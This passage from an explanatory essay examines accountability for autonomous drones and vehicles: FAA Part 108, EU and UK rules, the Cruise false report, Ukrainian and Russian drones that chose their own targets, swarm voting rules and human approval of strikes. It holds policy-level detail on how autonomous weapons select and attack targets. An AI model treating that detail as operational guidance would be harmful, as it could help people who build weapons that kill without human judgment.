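Supporters of the change say that Part 107 puts a company's responsibilities on an employee. A company that wants permission for unusual flights has had to put the waiver in one person's name, which makes that person responsible and liable (DRONELIFE, 2025). This creates a problem for the company if the employee resigns, and for the employee if a drone crashes because of a decision made at headquarters. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, also complains in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that a patchwork of waivers has kept companies from growing.

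The best reason to hold the company responsible is that it makes most of the important decisions. It buys the drones, approves the routes and decides how many each coordinator will watch. In Tempe, Uber's managers removed the second person from the car, but only the person left in it was convicted. A rule that holds the company responsible first makes it harder to treat a low-paid employee as a moral crumple zone, provided the FAA enforces it against companies.

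The FAA gives a different reason for not requiring pilot certificates. It argues in its preamble that automation has reduced the pilot's role, so a test designed for pilots no longer suits the job. Pilot Institute, a training company, disagrees. According to DroneXL (2025), it told the FAA that airline dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of training even though they never touch an aircraft's controls. It wants coordinators to hold a Part 107 certificate with an extra rating for autonomous flights, and fears that companies will otherwise offer only minimal training.

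Dispatchers are a good comparison because aviation already certifies them for judgment, as it certifies pilots for flying skill. Airline rules also make the dispatcher and the captain jointly responsible for planning a flight. A Part 107 certificate would be a poor substitute because it requires a written test but no demonstration that the person can handle a fault. A better exam would require coordinators to find and deal with a failing drone among many healthy ones.

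A certificate also gives a pilot something to lose, because the FAA can suspend or revoke it, which may end the pilot's career. That threat can help a pilot refuse an unsafe order from a manager. A coordinator without a certificate has less to fear from the FAA but is also less independent of the company. This is a concern if coordinators are expected to stop doubtful flights, because their authority would come entirely from an employer that loses money on every stopped delivery.

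Other critics object to the loss of manual control. Public comments summarized in DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) warn that the rule would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground companies whose skilled pilots fly by hand. The second complaint is stronger. Part 108 would end new BVLOS waivers under Part 107, so a company that inspects bridges with one drone and one expert pilot might have no legal way to continue. Manual control offers little protection when a coordinator has 20 drones, because flying one by hand means neglecting the other 19. The coordinator needs a command that reliably sends a drone somewhere safe.

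It is also unclear how much an operations supervisor could fairly answer for. The FAA wants this person to be the final authority on safety, but a supervisor who can't hire more coordinators or refuse a contract doesn't really have that authority. If 60 drones are flying and one coordinator calls in sick, the supervisor has to be able to ground some of the drones. Otherwise the company could blame the supervisor for a staff shortage that its directors caused.

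#### Pilots of other aircraft

Part 108 could shift some responsibility from the company to the pilots of crewed aircraft. Drones must currently give way to crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would have to give way to drones in some places. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, the busiest controlled airspace, and flights over the most densely populated areas.

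DLA Piper reports that the proposal would also prohibit drones from using ADS-B Out, which many crewed aircraft use to broadcast their position to one another. Without that signal, the pilot of a crop-spraying plane might not see a small drone until the last few seconds, yet would have a duty to avoid it. If they collided, the pilot might have broken the rule even though the drone's software was in a better position to prevent the collision. In January 2026, the FAA reopened its proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, and asked for more comments on these provisions.

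### What an investigator could establish

The proposed records would establish many of the basic facts. Suppose a delivery drone drops onto a parked car at 14:12. The table lists what an investigator could learn from the records and reports the FAA names, and what they would still have to find elsewhere.

| Question | Record or report | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the drone go? | Flight path, altitudes, origin, destination and landing place | Why the software chose that path |
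| Who was assigned to it? | Names of the staff for each flight | Whether they were paying attention |
| How many other drones did they have? | Names and times for all the company's flights | How many of those drones needed help |
| Had they learned the job? | Training records | Whether they had practiced with this fault |
| Had the drone failed before? | Mechanical faults, inspections and reported incidents | Incidents the company did not report |
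| Had anyone changed its design or software? | The manufacturer's records of each configuration | Whether the change caused the crash |

No single record in the FAA's list gives the number of drones a coordinator was supervising, but an investigator could count the flights in progress at 14:12 that list the coordinator's name. If there were 20 and the manufacturer allowed 15, the company would have broken the limit. If the manufacturer allowed 20, the investigator could ask what tests supported that number, and the answer might shift much of the responsibility from the coordinator to the manufacturer.

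The FAA's list does not include what was on the coordinator's screen, when an alarm sounded or which commands the coordinator sent. In Tempe, investigators needed the car's data and footage from a camera inside it to learn what the software had detected and where Rafaela Vasquez was looking. Without similar data, investigators could establish that a coordinator was responsible for a drone but not whether the coordinator had any chance to save it. A company could save the display and the commands for every flight. It should decide in advance who may see these recordings, because coordinators who expect managers to search them for small mistakes may be reluctant to intervene.

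Companies would also have to report more. Part 107 requires a report after a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 in damage to other people's property. The proposal keeps a $500 threshold for damage but adds unplanned landings, lost control or communication, security breaches that cause a loss of control, and failures of the data services that help keep drones apart. Most of these events injure no one. If a drone model made 30 unplanned landings in a month, the FAA could act before someone was hurt, and the manufacturer would find it harder to claim later that an injury was unforeseeable.

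Reports to a regulator do not inform the public. AOPA (2025), an association of aircraft owners and pilots, joined other crewed-aviation groups in asking the FAA to publish comprehensive data on drone operations and incidents. Such data would also help the owner of the damaged car, who otherwise has only the company's word that the crash was a freak event.

### Europe keeps the pilot

The European Union's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, counts a supervisor as a remote pilot if they monitor the course of a drone that flies automatically and can intervene to change it at any time. Under the EU's drone rules, Regulation 2019/947, a company normally needs an authorization, based on a risk assessment, to fly drones beyond visual line of sight. It must also designate a competent remote pilot for each flight.

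The pilot has duties of their own. They must not work when unfit because of tiredness, illness or alcohol, and must stop a flight that may endanger people, property or other aircraft. After an accident, an investigator can therefore examine both the company's plan and the pilot's conduct. If no remote pilot can intervene, as with a fully autonomous drone, the company must properly allocate the pilot's tasks to someone or something else.

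This avoids the main weakness of the American proposal, because a trained individual keeps a personal duty to stop dangerous flights. It still has the same weakness as Part 107 when one pilot supervises ten drones. The pilot must stop any flight that becomes dangerous, but may not notice the danger in time. A fair investigator would ask whether the pilot could have noticed, which depends on the company's displays and staffing.

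European airline rules offer a remedy for the operations supervisor's lack of power. They require an airline to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that its activities are funded and carried out properly. A similar condition in Part 108 would prevent a company from appointing an operations supervisor who lacks the authority to pay for another coordinator.

### Driverless cars with remote staff

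Robotaxi companies already use remote staff who each help many vehicles. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, said in 2023 that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The assistants sent guidance to a car when its software had low confidence, and did not watch each car continuously.

A crash in San Francisco that October showed how much holding a company responsible depends on honest reports. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal road safety regulator. It later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The human driver caused the first collision, but regulators needed to know about the dragging to judge whether Cruise's cars were safe.

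Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that withholds safety information or gives false information can be prosecuted, with heavier penalties if the matter is connected to a death or serious injury. The company must also nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it provides, and that person can be prosecuted too. This lets the public hold a specific person to account without blaming whoever was on shift.

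The Act divides the rest of the responsibility between two roles, and one company may hold both. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. If nobody on board is in charge of the car during a journey, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems along the way, such as a breakdown.

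This division would help to assign responsibility for an event like the San Francisco power cut. The self-driving entity would answer for it if Waymo's cars had requested help at dark traffic signals when they could have crossed safely, and the licensed operator would answer for any shortage of staff to respond. Drone law could divide responsibility in the same way between the manufacturer that decides when a drone requests help and the company that decides how many people are available to give it.

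Britain also doesn't rely on constant human attention. Under the Act, a car does not count as traveling autonomously if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings to intervene immediately. A company therefore can't get authorization for software that, like Uber's, is safe only when an alert person is ready to brake. A person in the driver's seat may still have to take over when the car signals, but is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself before then.

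Drone regulators could adopt that test for flights with one coordinator and many drones. The company would have to show that each drone remains acceptably safe when nobody is watching it, and could count the coordinator as extra protection. The test would be demanding for a drone above a crowded street, but less so for one that can land safely almost anywhere. Britain has not yet tried the full scheme on its roads. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

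## Who answers for armed drones and swarms

Britain's test for driverless cars is whether a car is safe when nobody is watching it. An armed drone is meant to do harm, so its test is whether it attacks only what its commander may lawfully attack. The traditional safeguard is to have a person approve each strike and answer for it.

Sending a drone home when it loses contact is a safeguard that is harder to keep in war than in parcel delivery. If an armed drone turns back, its target may keep firing, so armies have a strong reason to let drones finish attacks alone.

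### What it takes to approve each strike

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that human approval depends on a working communications link, time to decide, and a person with attention to spare. He thinks the war in Ukraine has undermined all three, and he calls the requirement for approval "effectively dead".

Carey cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who describes a zone about 25 kilometers deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Radio jamming there routinely cuts pilots off from their aircraft, so many drones carry software that completes the attack. The pilot chooses a target, the software locks on, and the drone flies the last few hundred meters by itself.

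A pilot may be unable to call off a drone strike after locking on to a target. Suppose a drone flies at 25 meters per second and locks on from 500 meters away, reaching the target 20 seconds later. If the link fails and an ambulance then stops beside the target, the pilot can't see the ambulance or stop the attack. To be able to stop a strike, the pilot needs a link almost until impact, not only at the moment of approval.

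Supervisors cannot keep up when drones propose targets faster than people can check them, which Carey says crews already report. If ten drones each propose a target every five minutes, their supervisor gets a new one every 30 seconds. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, the supervisor can check the targets from only three drones and has to approve the rest on trust, which Carey calls "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

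Some of these problems have remedies. A drone can trail an optical fiber, which nobody can jam, and more staff can share the checking, but neither helps when the target will be gone in ten seconds.

Human approval still works with fiber-optic drones and where jamming is light, as Carey himself accepts, so "effectively dead" is too strong. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with roughly 100 small drones, reportedly with one pilot for each, as Burak Oktenli recalls in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026). According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, the only AI targeting in wide use until now has locked on after a person has chosen the target.

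### Drones that selected their own targets

In two reported cases in this war, drones killed people without anyone having picked the final target. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that his drones had killed Russian soldiers this way in a 2024 test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar. Ten drones cut their communications, searched an area with onboard AI and attacked what they found. At least two soldiers died, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026).

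AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He added that his company had not repeated the trial. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed his claim. The drones sent back no video, so they left no images to show whether any of the soldiers was wounded or trying to surrender.

Ukraine officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets on their own. But its former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said its forces are testing such systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, Meduza reports. The government can call this testing, but people in the area face the same danger as they would if the weapons were fielded.

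There is more physical evidence for the second case. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of that drone and others of the same type. They found cameras but no antennas for contact with a pilot. They also found a small Nvidia computer that held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. The drone had flown in a group of about six that sent no radio signals.

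The experts believe that people programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and that its software was meant to pick out propane tanks on arrival. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, without reaching the tanks. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

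These findings come from one side of the war. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Russia has not acknowledged the incident. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Still, the missing antennas and the recovered code are hard to explain if a pilot was steering.

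Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, since people had selected a category of target rather than a victim. He argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably is unlikely to face trial. That is a difficulty for some future cases, but it describes this one poorly, because anyone who sends explosives to a gas station in a city can foresee civilian deaths. A human pilot who hit the same building might have killed the same three people.

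The accountability gap in Zaporizhzhia is therefore mostly practical. Somebody chose the gas station as a target, but outsiders don't know who, and the government that does know has said nothing. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build such weapons to be liable. This makes sense for whoever wrote the targeting code, but less so for Nvidia, which says it doesn't sell the computer in Russia and can't track resales of a product it markets to students and start-ups.

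### How a swarm reaches a decision

When drones attack as a swarm, some rule has to turn their separate readings into one action. Oktenli describes three such rules and argues that each assigns responsibility differently.

Under a rule of unanimity, a small group attacks only when every member's own threshold for attacking is met. Oktenli thinks Ukrainian drone teams worked roughly like this early in the war. Responsibility is fairly easy to trace because a person confirmed each step and the confirmation is on record.

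When a swarm relies on numbers, its planners accept losing many drones as long as enough reach their targets. Responsibility spreads across the whole swarm, so an investigator who studies one drone learns little about whether the operation was lawful and has to reconstruct how the swarm behaved.

Under a leader rule, one drone or control element coordinates and the rest follow. Analysts have often described Russian long-range strikes this way. Responsibility is easy to assign in principle, because it lies with whoever set the leader's parameters. But an enemy who deceives the leader deceives every follower, so investigators also have to ask whether whoever set the parameters understood what the followers would do.

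The choice of rule also affects how often a swarm attacks the wrong target. Suppose five drones are looking at a truck. Each drone's software correctly classifies trucks as military or civilian 90 percent of the time, and the drones' errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of attacking a civilian truck | Chance of attacking a military truck |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |
| Any three must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
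| The leader decides | 10% | 90% |

A commander who requires unanimity almost never hits a civilian truck but lets four in ten military trucks escape. A majority rule catches nearly all the military trucks but puts civilians at much greater risk. Whoever picks the rule makes this trade-off before launch and should be able to defend it.

The reassuring figures hold only if the drones' errors are independent, and in a real swarm they may not be. If all five drones run the same software and it mistakes a certain kind of bus for an army truck, they may all make the same mistake. In the worst case, the risk to civilians is 10 percent under every rule, and agreement among the drones does not reduce it.

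The example also exposes a weakness in Oktenli's account of unanimity. Responsibility was easy to trace in the early Ukrainian teams because people gave the confirmations. If software gives all five, the drones can agree unanimously without anyone having judged the target. Accountability depends on where the rule involves a person, and Oktenli's main recommendation addresses this. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must already review new weapons for legality, and he wants the reviewers to identify the point at which a human makes a judgment in each way a swarm can operate.

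In the OFFSET exercises, a commander made that judgment by choosing a plan for the whole swarm. This may be enough for the commander to answer for a search of empty buildings, but it is a weak basis for a decision to kill someone the commander never saw.

### What a tamper-proof record can prove

An investigator examining a strike needs to know what the software detected and when. Oktenli would require every autonomous weapon to keep a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. It should show whether the sensors agreed, what probability the software gave to its classification, which features produced that figure, and whether the classification fluctuated. Such a record would have been useful after the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, which began with false identifications.

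The record is only as accurate as the data that goes into it. Suppose an enemy spends three weeks parking decoy vehicles behind a clinic and sending false radio signals from the yard, until the swarm's shared map marks the yard as a vehicle depot. When the swarm attacks, its record shows that all the sensors agreed and that the software put the probability of a depot at 96 percent. Nobody has altered the record, but its description of the clinic's yard as a depot is wrong.

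An investigator can discover the error only with evidence that did not pass through the swarm, such as a satellite photograph or a nurse's testimony. Oktenli therefore treats ensuring that the inputs are true as a separate duty from keeping good logs, and one that armies forget more easily. An army could meet part of this duty by recording the source and date of every item on the map and having someone check important items against an independent source before the attack.

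Many armed drones explode, and a jammed drone can't transmit its log. Small Wars Journal warns that such weapons may leave little evidence behind. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did partly because some of the drones failed to detonate and the computer was not encrypted. They could tell from the code what the drone was looking for, but not who had sent it. A commander's orders should therefore be stored somewhere other than on the drone.

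### Answering for the program and the map

If nobody can approve each strike, an army can hold people responsible for the decisions they still have time to make. Carey proposes that the commander choose the drone's program, which sets the kinds of target it may attack, the rules it applies and how much it may do alone. The commander would also mark on a map where and when each level of autonomy is allowed.

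The first decision has a precedent on warships with the Aegis defense system. The commander selects a set of instructions for the expected threats, and the system then intercepts missiles without the commander approving each one. Carey thinks this is not enough for drones. A single flight may pass over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty field, which call for different instructions, and a jammed drone cannot receive new ones.

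He proposes loading the map before launch. Commanders would divide the area into cells, rate the risk in each, and set a limit on autonomy that expires at a fixed time. Testers would separately certify how well each type of drone performs each task. The drone's onboard navigation instruments and clock can keep working under jamming, so it can change its behavior when it crosses a boundary or time runs out. Armies already use maps in a similar way when they declare no-fire areas or open an area to attack for a limited period.

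For example, a drone might be certified to attack armored vehicles by itself in open country. One cell on its map is farmland, where scouts have found no civilians or friendly troops. The commander allows autonomous attacks there from 02:00 to 03:00. The next cell contains a hospital, and this type of drone needs a person's approval to attack there.

| Time | Position and link | What the drone may do |
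|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Farmland, jammed | Attack an armored vehicle by itself |
| 02:25 | Hospital cell, jammed | Hold fire, since nobody can approve |
| 02:40 | Hospital cell, link restored | Attack if a person approves |
| 03:05 | Farmland, time expired | Hold fire until it receives a new permission |

When a drone navigates without satellites, its estimate of its position drifts. If the estimate could be wrong by 150 meters, the drone might be over the hospital cell while its instruments place it 100 meters inside the farmland. It should therefore not attack on its own within 150 meters of the boundary. Carey would refuse to certify any drone whose position error is too large for the cell.

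Suppose that at 02:15 an ambulance leaves the hospital by a farm track, and the drone destroys it after mistaking it for an armored vehicle. Investigators can ask who drew the boundary, what that person knew about the track, and whether the testers had ever tested the software with an ambulance. The commander is to blame if he or she knew that ambulances used the track, and the testers are to blame if they hid a known weakness. If everyone took reasonable care, there may still be no one to blame, but investigators can explain to the families what went wrong.

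This is better than a signature given in three seconds. It also fits the comparison with a dog's handler, who does not have to foresee every bite but must understand and contain the danger.

#### Stale maps and doubtful certificates

The ambulance shows the plan's main weakness, which is that a jammed drone can't receive a new map. Carey rejects relying on the program alone for a similar reason, because a jammed drone can't receive a new program. If families flee across the farmland at 02:20, the drone will keep treating it as empty until 03:00. Carey accepts that keeping the map right as the battle moves "is the real work".

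Shorter permissions would help, but someone has to renew them more often. An area ten kilometers square, divided into cells 500 meters wide, has 400 cells. If each permission lasts an hour, a commander who reviews every cell has nine seconds for each. That is too little attention per decision, the same problem that made approving individual strikes unworkable. Larger cells and longer permissions reduce the work, but they also make it more likely that a cell contains someone who shouldn't be there.

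Carey expects AI to become better than people at rating cells, and he would welcome machine-drafted maps as long as a person makes the final decision. But automation bias affects map readers too. A commander who accepts 400 machine ratings at a glance is signing off in the way Carey criticizes, and each approval now covers every attack in the cell. His plan therefore works best where few cells need autonomy and most of the map stays under a stricter rule.

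Testers can't reproduce everything an enemy will try, and a drone certified in spring may fail in autumn because the enemy has changed its camouflage. Small Wars Journal points out that military institutions grew up around hardware that stays much the same for years, whereas a software update can alter a weapon within a week. A certificate should cover one version of the software and lapse when that version changes, though this would slow the updates that armies want most.

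An "empty" cell may also contain enemy soldiers, and the law protects those who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Kokhanovskyy's drones attacked everything in a chosen area, with no exception for these soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. That restriction would make Carey's farmland cell easier to justify, since a drone allowed to attack only tanks would not target a man with his hands up. But tanks have people inside, so the restriction would only reduce the problem.

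### The case for approving every strike

In the Small Wars Journal article, Gerald Mako argues for keeping human judgment in every decision to kill. He says the law requires a person to weigh whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and that software which processes data quickly does not do this. He also fears that two autonomous forces could escalate a crisis before anyone could intervene, much as trading programs can crash a stock market. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will eliminate human targeting entirely.

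Human approval of each target also gives an investigator someone who looked at that target on the day of the strike. A commander who rated a square of farmland can explain the rating, but not why a drone struck a particular van ten minutes later.

Carey replies that a safeguard which works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. This is true of hurried approval, which gives everyone false confidence, but not of approval that fails because the link is down. If the rule is "no approval, no attack", jamming protects anyone the drone would have hit by mistake. The army also misses targets, and perhaps loses soldiers, as a result. That trade-off may be unacceptable near the front but acceptable above a town, and Carey's own hospital cell accepts it.

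The two sides are closer than they sound. Both would require a person's approval for an ordinary drone near a hospital. They disagree about the farmland, where Mako objects on principle and Carey replies that insisting on approval will produce only the appearance of approval.

#### The school in Minab

Approval by a person does not help much if that person has bad information. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In the same war, Maven, a military system that uses Palantir's AI software to help people find and choose targets, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is more than one every 90 seconds, but many people were working at once, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

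The cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

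Different people would be responsible under each explanation. If the intelligence was outdated, the fault lies with whoever should have updated the file, and if warnings were ignored, with whoever received them. If staff relied too heavily on the software, much of the responsibility lies with commanders who set a pace that left no time to check it. Until the findings are public, outsiders cannot know which explanation is correct, or whether all three are. The case still weakens the assumption that human approval is a sufficient safeguard, since by every published account people, not an autonomous weapon, made the final decision.

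### Pilots who also command drones

The US Air Force plans to give some of this work to fighter pilots. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from a pilot. The Air Force has ordered two designs into production and wants at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026).

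On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the service's purchasing office, warned that the plan could overwhelm those pilots. He said military crews in general already faced a "massive cognitive load" that was more than they could handle in real time. Once every sensor is connected, he added, "we risk drowning people in the data".

It is unclear how many drones each pilot will command, though past proposals range from three to eight. In simulators, pilots on the ground had trouble timing the routes of five aircraft, even without a jet of their own to fly. If flying the fighter took half of a pilot's attention and each drone took a tenth, five drones would use up the rest. The pilot could command at most two without going above 70 percent, the level beyond which people tend to perform worse.

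Cropsey was giving a warning, not reporting a measurement, and the Air Force has several years to improve the controls before the drones enter service. He wants the pilot's choices to be as simple as using a phone. That would demand less of the pilot's attention, but a simple display leaves out information. If it shows a red triangle and an attack button, the pilot can decide quickly but can't explain why the triangle was red. Designers who choose what to leave out should expect to answer for some of the pilot's mistakes.

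### What the rules require

American policy does not settle the argument between Carey and Mako. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, governs how the American military develops and fields autonomous weapons. Its 2023 revision strengthened testing and review, according to Small Wars Journal. The revision kept the central requirement that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

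The directive leaves some doubt about what is appropriate, especially under jamming. Carey could argue that a commander who chooses the program and draws the map has exercised enough judgment, and Mako could disagree. Mako wants the Pentagon to state when a weapon may act without a person. A clear answer would help courts as well as soldiers, because it is hard to discipline an officer for breaking an undefined standard.

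International talks have moved slowly. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible future accord. Among these elements, the chair's summary lists human judgment and control, limits on risk, and measures on responsibility and accountability, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

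The delegations agreed on wording that they interpreted differently. Russia told the same meeting that each state should decide what form human control takes, which would let a state count almost anything as control. Austria complained that a few delegations had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the experts' text assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons. The text also does little to address the period after a drone loses contact, when only the decisions people made before launch can matter.

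On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting formal negotiations. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

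The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", but campaigners called it a delay. The campaigners have the better case on timing, because both countries in the Ukraine war are already testing drones that select their own targets. Until there is an accord, commanders and engineers will probably decide what counts as human control, and they are also the people who would have to answer for a lack of it.
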